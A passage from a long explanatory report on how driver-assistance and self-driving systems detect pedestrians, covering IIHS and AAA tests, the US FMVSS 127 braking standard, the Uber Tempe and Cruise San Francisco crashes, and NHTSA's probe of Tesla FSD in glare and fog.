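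The gain from zero to 60% applies only to an adult in the open at one speed. AAA did not repeat the child test, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 89% collision rate for the child.

### The dummy's clothes

In the standard IIHS test, the adult and child dummies both wear a black shirt and blue trousers. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS researchers changed the outfit and drove three 2023 models at an adult dummy at 25 mph in the dark. The cars used low beams, and the crossing had either no street lighting or one of two levels of light. The brighter level, 20 lux, is the federal recommendation. The table gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy.

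| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit | Honda CR-V, 20 lux | Mazda CX-5, unlit | Mazda CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every trial but one, when it slowed by more than 80%. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. Neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, and IIHS does not know why. The strips' pattern resembles the one on American road workers' clothing and helps human drivers to recognise a moving person. More light did not always help either. The CR-V slowed by 95% for the dummy in white at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux. In AAA's 2025 test, high-visibility clothing also had mixed effects at night, from better avoidance to a complete loss of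 detection, though by day the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy in such clothing.

The CR-V had earned an "advanced" grade in the IIHS night rating. Its results with other clothes show the risk that a manufacturer who knows a test's dummy, speed and outfit can adjust the software until the car passes. There is no evidence that Honda did this. A detector can also fail on unfamiliar clothing because its training images contained little of it, and the danger to pedestrians is the same in either case. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes room for improvement in situations that the safety tests leave out.

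Defenders of fixed tests reply that repeatable scenarios let engineers compare cars fairly and give carmakers a target, and the evidence supports them. When IIHS introduced a harder test of braking behind other vehicles in 2024, three of the first ten small SUVs did well. In a later group of 30 vehicles, 22 earned one of the top two grades, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The comparison is rough because the groups contained different types of vehicle. The 27% fall in pedestrian crashes is better evidence because it comes from real roads, where nobody knows the scenario in advance.

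That benefit was absent on unlit roads, and the IIHS ratings covered only daylight until 2022. Carmakers may have improved only what IIHS measured, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because darkness makes detection harder for cameras regardless of the ratings. The possibility is still a reason for testers to vary the dummies' clothes, the lighting and the timing in ways that carmakers can't predict. Campaigners who have driven Teslas at child mannequins do vary the scene, but their tests are less controlled and they have a position to promote.

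### The US braking standard

Ratings reward good braking but do not require it. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit AEB to nearly all new American cars by 2022, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its vehicles. The promise did not guarantee how well the systems would work. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards, and in 2024 the department's highway safety agency, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127.

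National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* lists the standard's main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when it is about to hit a vehicle, and at up to 45 mph when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Braking at 45 mph may only reduce the force of the impact, but in the standard's test scenarios the car must avoid contact altogether.

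In one scenario, a child dummy crosses from behind parked cars, as in AAA's test, while the car travels at up to 50 km/h (31 mph). Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, has long run a similar test. Its protocols of the early 2020s went up to 60 km/h (37 mph), but gave partial credit to a car that slowed sharply and still hit the dummy. Euro NCAP's ratings influence buyers, whereas a car that fails an American standard cannot legally be sold in the United States.

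A no-contact rule is also statistically demanding. A system that fails in 5% of runs has only a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without touching a dummy, and one that fails in 1% has an 82% chance. A carmaker that wants to be sure of passing needs a failure rate far below what five runs could reveal. The standard also covers ranges of speed, which makes it harder to tune a car to a single published speed.

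The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, calling compliance practically impossible with available technology. According to Carrier Management (2025), it objects mainly to the requirement to stop behind another vehicle from 62 mph, which it considers unrealistic, and not to the child scenario. The Alliance also argues that the standard would make cars brake erratically and confuse their drivers. Phantom braking does occur. NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints of it, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, although FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks.

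NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Carrier Management (2024) reported that David Harkey, the president of IIHS, welcomed the standard but thought the five-year wait was unnecessary. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the proposal would also clarify the tolerances for test speed and add a check that the system can detect its own malfunctions.

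The extension is still a proposal, although that headline and several others describe it as settled. As of December 2026, the 2029 deadline remains the law. The carmakers' lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. AAA's results partly support both sides. Cars avoided no night-time collisions in 2019 and most of them in 2025, which is rapid progress, but a 40% collision rate with an adult at 25 mph is still far from no contact.

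## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: people detected but misjudged

On AAA's test track, a Chevrolet Malibu warned of the child dummy ahead but barely slowed. Two automated driving systems failed in a similar way with people on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman 5.6 seconds after its sensors detected her. In October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco whom its software had tracked for more than half a minute, and then dragged her along the street. A month later, the news site The Intercept described internal Cruise documents about how the company's cars handled children.

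### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own experimental driving software. At 9:58 pm the car was driving itself at about 44 mph along a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road ahead of the car, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

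| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
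| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so after most changes it treated the woman as stationary. Once a label had lasted long enough for the software to collect new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. None of its predictions showed her crossing in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

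The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next. It never gave the woman that label, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Uber's operators, however, told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them.

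A correct forecast could have saved the woman even if it had come only 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled her a bicycle. The car was then still about 50 metres from the point of collision. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in braking to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to develop. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained.

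### Braking withheld, and an operator looking down

When a situation called for harder braking than Uber's software allowed, the software first withheld the brakes for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and look for another path, or gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression," because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. By then the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

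The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that Uber disabled a useful backup without an equivalent replacement.

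The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up only in the last second. Four days later, a police officer driving the same car along the same road at night could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see someone, so the test overstates how far away a normal driver would notice a pedestrian. But the NTSB found that the pedestrian had been in clear view throughout the last 5.6 seconds before impact, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the impact.

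The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Uber's weak safety culture contributed, as did the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's poor oversight of testing. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system can be expected to fail, so safety depends on the human backup. Uber had weakened that backup by cutting each car's crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017 and by rarely checking the cabin videos that would have revealed inattention. In a driverless robotaxi, which has no operator, the same software errors would be the main cause of a crash.

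After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber then reran the crash in simulation with a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time to miss her. This supports the view that the software's rules were at fault, not the sensors. However, Uber's engineers knew which case they had to solve, so the result does not show how the car would have handled other unusual pedestrians.

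### Cruise's documents about children

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021, with no operator in the car to catch errors. The Intercept reported in November 2023 that, according to Cruise's own safety staff, its software lacked a high-precision classifier for small pedestrians, a component that could reliably tell a child from an adult. The staff worried that a car might therefore fail to take extra care around children. TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* adds that they feared the cars might drive too fast at crosswalks or near children, and that they had too little data on scenes involving children.

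One assessment of a simulated encounter concluded that "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child", which Futurism quoted in the title of *Based on the simulation results, we can't rule out*. In a physical test, a Cruise car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror at 28 mph. The Intercept also reported that Cruise had reduced its daytime operation. Fewer children are on the streets at night, so such a cut would lower the risk without improving the software.

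Cruise replied that its cars did detect children but did not always classify them as children, and that the cars had done better than a human benchmark in its tests. Its spokesman Erik Moser told TheStreet that The Intercept was "misrepresenting" its practices. Cruise had a fair point about the wording, because a car can stop for a child even if it classifies her as a small adult. Jalopnik's headline *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*, for instance, blurs the difference between that mistake and missing the child altogether.

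The label still affects what the car does before it has to stop. A car travelling at 28 mph cannot stop for a child who runs out 10 metres ahead, so it must slow down or move over before the child runs. An adult at the same spot is less likely to run out, so software that cannot tell children from adults must either slow down for everyone, which makes the taxi very slow, or give children no more room than adults. The documents suggest that Cruise's cars risked the latter.

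Cruise's reply also doesn't explain the dummy test, in which the car detected the dummy and still passed too close to it. The car did not have to classify the dummy as a toddler to leave enough room for its mirror. One test is little evidence of how often this would happen, since nobody outside the company knows how many similar runs went well.

The two sides also disagree about how the cars compared with human drivers. Futurism, drawing on The Intercept, says that Cruise's robotaxis were less safe around children than the average ride-hail driver, according to the company's own documents, and that they got worse at identifying children while Cruise was trying to fix the problem. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different tests or dates. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith found it "pretty striking" that managers apparently kept the cars running after such a memo.

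Futurism notes that no Cruise car is known to have hit a child. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the cars had driven only a little over five million miles, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, some of them with a human supervisor. By the rule of three, no such collisions in five million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 1.7 million miles.

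In October 2023, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* describes the four incidents behind it. In one, captured on video, a Cruise car accelerated into a crosswalk while two women and two children were slowly crossing. The person who posted the video wrote that the car had driven through a stop sign. The video cannot show whether the software failed to detect the pedestrians or detected them and went ahead anyway.

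### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Another of the four incidents ended Cruise's driverless service in the city. At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan moved off side by side from a green light. A woman had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her, carried her a short way and threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

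Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise's filing includes a redacted version of the analysis, from which these times come.

| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 | slowing for a red light | Lidar detects the woman on the pavement, and the software labels her a pedestrian |
| 7.9 | accelerating | She steps into the crosswalk |
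| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| 1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres before the point of contact |
| 0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steers slightly right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the software made none of the errors seen in Tempe. It labelled her correctly, kept the label and tracked her across two streets. It also tracked the Nissan correctly. The planner then checked whether either of them was likely to cross the robotaxi's path but, according to Exponent, did not check whether they might collide with each other. Because the woman had already left its lane, the robotaxi kept accelerating.

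Cruise's summary says the robotaxi "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent's figures support that by the standard of a human driver. People typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and about another second to brake. A computer can react much faster. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. If it had treated the Nissan's collision as a danger to itself, it would have had 2.1 seconds in which to make that request. If it had waited until she landed in its lane, it would have had to request braking immediately. Braking after that, but no later than 0.25 seconds before contact, would still have reduced the force of the impact.

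### Twenty feet

As the technology blogger Luu stresses in his notes on the investigation, the robotaxi stopped after the impact and then started moving again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay where they were after some types of collision, and to pull over after others so that they didn't block traffic. The software misread this frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise says a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move. According to Carrier Management, Exponent's report lists a third error, the software's failure to detect where the woman was.

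The robotaxi had tracked her consistently until shortly after the Nissan hit her. She was then against another car, then on the ground, and finally under the robotaxi. Even there she was visible to at least one sensor, since Cruise's filing says one of the car's cameras filmed the dragging. A person would probably have realized she was under the car, because she fell in front of it, there was a bump, and she did not reappear. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that a human driver would have performed better. That judgment makes most sense for the seconds after the impact, since Exponent thought a human would probably have hit her too.

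In Tempe, the impact pushed the woman under Uber's Volvo, and 1.7 seconds later the car's restraint system tightened the operator's seat belt because its sensors indicated that the car might be leaving the road. The NTSB concluded that the system had reacted to a second contact with the woman's body. That mistake had no worse consequences, but in both the Uber and Cruise cars, a sensor registered a bump and the software misidentified the cause.

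Remote assistance did not help either. According to notes that a Cruise employee took days later, one remote worker in Arizona saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither gave an interview to investigators, so it is unclear whether they had a chance to stop the car.

In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), sent on 27 November, NHTSA asked Cruise about abilities that an ordinary detection score doesn't measure. It asked how well the company's cars could identify children and pedestrians who had fallen over, how they dealt with an imminent conflict between other road users, and whether they could link a detected collision to the particular person they had hit.

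A benchmark that checks only for a box around each person would credit Uber's system with detecting the woman in Tempe from about 107 metres away, and Cruise's with detecting the toddler dummy and, for about 35 seconds, the woman in San Francisco. A benchmark that also required the label "pedestrian" would have counted the woman in Tempe as a miss in every frame, and one with a separate class for children would have penalised Cruise's weak classifier. But no score based on boxes and labels would have revealed the one-second delay in Uber's braking, the gap that Cruise's car left beside the dummy, or Cruise's car pulling over with a person underneath it. Lowering the miss rate would therefore remove only some of the danger.

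### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials about the crash. The firm's report, included in Cruise's filing, describes a company preoccupied with its reputation. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, staff had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. They showed journalists a slowed-down version. At 12:16 am they drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. This was wrong, but the drafters did not yet know it.

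At 3:45 am, an engineering director told colleagues in an internal chat channel that the car had driven on with the woman underneath. A full 45-second video from the car's cameras confirmed this later that morning. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. They had decided to let the "video speak for itself" and expected the officials to ask questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise never told journalists about the dragging.

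Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive its regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Some evidence supports this conclusion. NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours, and Cruise discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators, and it could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

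The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California, and Cruise then stopped driving nationwide. In November the company recalled its whole fleet to change the software (Krisher, 2023, *GM’s Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*). NHTSA's inquiry continued after the recall, and the agency sent its long list of questions later that month.

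Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned afterwards and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened inquiries. Cruise paid the injured woman a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had been less than truthful. GM closed Cruise in December 2024.

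## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and tests with child mannequins

Tesla owners who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, must watch the road, as Uber's operator was supposed to do in Tempe when she failed to notice the woman ahead in time. FSD relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA is investigating whether it warns drivers in time when glare or fog impairs the cameras' view. Campaigners have separately tested what the car does near a child-sized mannequin when the driver does not intervene.

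### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

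By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, says Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles. It also listed six more recent incidents to examine and suspects that gaps in Tesla's data have hidden others.

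The suspected defect also changed. In 2024 it was a failure to react properly to poor visibility, and in 2026 it became a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The newer wording puts less weight on how well FSD drives in fog and more on whether it warns the driver in time when it can't drive well.

The nine crashes are much better evidence of a particular fault, in which the software kept driving on poor images and alerted the driver late or not at all, than of how FSD compares with human drivers. People crash in fog too, and nine crashes among millions of cars do not show that FSD is worse. To compare the two, NHTSA would need to know how far FSD has driven in such weather, but it has asked Tesla only for mileage by month, model and driving mode.

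### How degradation detection works

A camera facing a low sun records a patch of white. In fog, a car ahead has almost the same brightness as the air around it. In either case the detector may detect nothing, just as it would on an empty road, so the planning software needs a separate signal that the images have become unreliable. Tesla's "degradation detection" is meant to recognise when the cameras no longer have a usable view and alert the driver. Tesla introduced the function in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar from its cars.

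Degradation detection, like any other kind of detection, involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms, and drivers who get too many false warnings will learn to ignore them. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter sent on 2 July, the agency asks for counts of misses and false alarms, the threshold, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asks whether Tesla's attempts to reduce false braking in poor visibility led to more missed detections.

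In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. If a driver approaching a stationary vehicle at 65 mph (29.1 m/s) does nothing until the alert, the car covers 44 metres in the 1.5 seconds that AAA allows for moving a foot to the brake, then another 60 metres while braking hard on a dry road. The alert must therefore come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at that speed.

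An attentive driver can see fog without an alert, but seeing it does not tell the driver whether FSD can cope with it. NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that it was their job to step in. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video described it struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

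NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and has requested any safety tests it ran. Without the chime, a driver looking out of the side window would miss the message. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers annoying false alarms. The change could not have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023.

### Tesla's update and the missing radar

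Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day it began work on an update to degradation detection. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. An earlier warning still might not have given the drivers enough time to react, and Tesla did not claim that the update might have affected the other six crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated version.

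Tesla has described a different improvement, "direct photon counting", as a way to eliminate the effect of glare. The name suggests that the software works from the camera's raw light readings, before image processing discards detail in very bright areas. That might help against a low sun, but the software could not recover light that fog or dust had scattered before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars that use the technique.

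Radar works in fog, and it could also show that the cameras had failed by detecting a solid object where the images showed none. Musk argues that an ordinary radar's errors confuse the software more than its measurements help. He conceded in messages to the editor of the news site Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says in response that high-resolution radars have been widely available for years.

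During the first phase, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, and has asked for the e-mails and test records behind it. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects hazards that cameras miss.

Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about radar, false braking and driver engagement (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, NHTSA, 2026). As of December 2026, there is no report of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case. The agency's 18-month target for an engineering analysis ends in September 2027, but the first phase took 17 months when its target was eight.

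### A mannequin beside a school bus

The Dawn Project, a campaign group that wants NHTSA to ban FSD, has staged tests with child-sized mannequins for years. It ran a Super Bowl advert on the subject in February 2023, according to HotHardware's *Tesla Fails School Bus Test In Disturbing Fashion*. The group carried out its most widely reported test on a public street in Austin, Texas, on 12 June 2025, shortly before Tesla launched robotaxis in the city. It worked with Tesla Takedown, a protest movement against the company, and used a Model Y running FSD version 13.2.9.

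The organisers hired a school bus and parked it on the far side of the street. According to The Austin Chronicle, the Tesla's driver set a route around the neighbourhood and back past the bus, then did not touch the brake or steering wheel. As the car accelerated to 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer moved the mannequin into the car's path, Streetsblog USA (2025) reports. The Dawn Project (2025) says the car illegally passed the bus and hit the mannequin in all eight runs. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reports six runs, all with the same result.

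It matters little whether the count was eight failures in eight runs or six in six. The rule for a clean score also applies when every run fails. If *p* is the true failure rate, the chance of *n* failures in *n* runs is *p*ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on the failure rate of 69% for eight runs and 61% for six. As with AAA's track runs, the bound applies only to that exact encounter, but chance is a poor explanation for the result.

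A better objection to the Austin test concerns timing. At 25 mph, even perfect software could not stop the car for a mannequin that appeared ten metres ahead, or for the bus if its lights came on when the car was already close. AAA timed its dummy with light barriers, whereas a volunteer timed the mannequin in Austin. Interpreting the eight collisions would require knowing how far the car was from the bus when the lights came on, and from the mannequin when it first came into view.

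The Austin Chronicle reports that after each impact the car paused for a few seconds, then continued along its route and ran over the mannequin again. A lack of time to react cannot explain the second impact, because the car had already stopped. Cruise's robotaxi made a similar mistake in San Francisco when it drove on after a collision.

The mannequin is another weakness. Streetsblog USA calls it inflatable and CleanTechnica (2025) calls it a cutout, so it may have looked less like a child to the cameras than AAA's dummy, which has swinging legs, and the car might not register hitting such a light object as a collision. However, Carscoops reports that the mannequin was moving across the road, so software that ignores stationary objects can't explain the result. And a car should avoid an obstacle of that size even if its software doesn't recognise it as a child.

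### Who ran the test, and who was driving

Dan O'Dowd, the founder of the Dawn Project, is chief executive of a company that offers competing driving software. CleanTechnica took the result seriously but warned that the organisers had "an ax to grind". O'Dowd's motives affect which scenarios the group chooses and which runs it shows, though not what the car did on video. He has carried out dozens of similar tests in other states. The Austin runs are good evidence that version 13.2.9 could fail in this way, but they don't show how often it failed at real school buses. A neutral laboratory could learn more by repeating the test with measured distances and adding runs with the bus alone and with the mannequin alone.

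Carscoops raises the more basic objection that Tesla tells owners to use FSD only with a "fully attentive driver", who would have braked for the bus. The test deliberately left out that driver, so it measured the software alone rather than the supervised system Tesla sells. According to HotHardware, critics reply that a product called Full Self-Driving should not need a human for something so basic.

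HotHardware also cites a March 2023 crash in North Carolina, in which a Tesla passed a stopped school bus and struck a child, who suffered a broken leg and a fractured neck. The site calls the car "self-driving", which could mean either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. Either way, the crash shows that a Tesla can fail to stop for a school bus even with a driver present.

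Version 13.2.9 is now two generations old. Tesla began releasing version 15 in November 2026 and promises "more natural speed handling in school zones", which does not cover stopped buses. The Austin result is therefore weak evidence of how the latest software would behave, but it is still a reason to test that software.

### A backup that seldom has to act

Both the NHTSA case and the Dawn Project's test turn on whether a human can be relied on to watch software that nearly always works. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Call a mistake that will cause a collision unless the driver steps in a critical error. Then

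miles per collision = miles per critical error / share of errors the driver fails to correct.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Miles per critical error | Share the driver fails to correct | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 25,000 | 1% | 2,500,000 |
| 25,000 | 10% | 250,000 |
| 25,000 | 25% | 100,000 |

Software that makes 25 times fewer errors makes the car 25 times safer only if the driver stays as alert as before. If the driver goes from missing 1% of the errors to missing 25%, the whole gain disappears. That is an extreme case, but rarer errors do tend to make drivers less alert. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct the original software about once a month and the improved version about once every two years.

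Drivers also cannot judge from experience how closely they need to watch FSD. By the rule of three, 12,000 miles without a critical error, about a year of driving, are compatible with a true rate as high as one every 4,000 miles. After a year without such an error, a driver may reasonably feel that FSD is safe but has far too little evidence to show it.

The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash documents how this can affect a supervisor's attention. Uber's operator was trained and knew the car was experimental, yet she often looked away from the road. One operator's case can't show how common such behaviour is, but Tesla owners have less training and no employer who might check the cabin video.

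Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a camera that follows their face and eyes. Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring will not work in poor light or when a hat or sunglasses hide the eyes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA opened a recall query four months later, partly because repaired cars had continued to crash.

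According to the release notes for version 15, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the attention monitoring now works more often with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the driving profiles that allow higher speeds. This is an odd choice, because drivers have less time to correct an error at high speed. Tesla says the new version improves "the critical intervention rate by 25x", but as *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out, the company doesn't define a critical intervention or give the baseline. Phil Duan, who helps to lead Tesla's self-driving work, wrote that the difference is hard to notice on a single drive and appears only over millions of miles, which would mean that owners can't check the claim themselves.

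Tesla's best counterargument is its crash record. It reports one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD on, against one per 2.0 million in Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. If drivers were failing to supervise FSD, one would expect a worse figure. But nobody has independently audited these numbers, and drivers choose when to use FSD, so the two sets of miles may differ in road and weather. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA asked in its letter about the last 15. FSD could also be dangerous in fog even if its average over all driving were excellent.

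NHTSA has worried that Tesla was encouraging the wrong drivers to use FSD. In an e-mail, Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, questioned a function that recommended FSD to drivers the car presumed to be drowsy. FSD requires continuous supervision, which drowsy people are among the least able to provide, even though they may well steer better with help. The product's name is also confusing. In the European Union, where at least twelve countries allow the system, Tesla sells it as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

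### Two unproven cases from October 2026

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring both officers inside. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones while it investigated an earlier fatal crash. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the Tesla's 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on.

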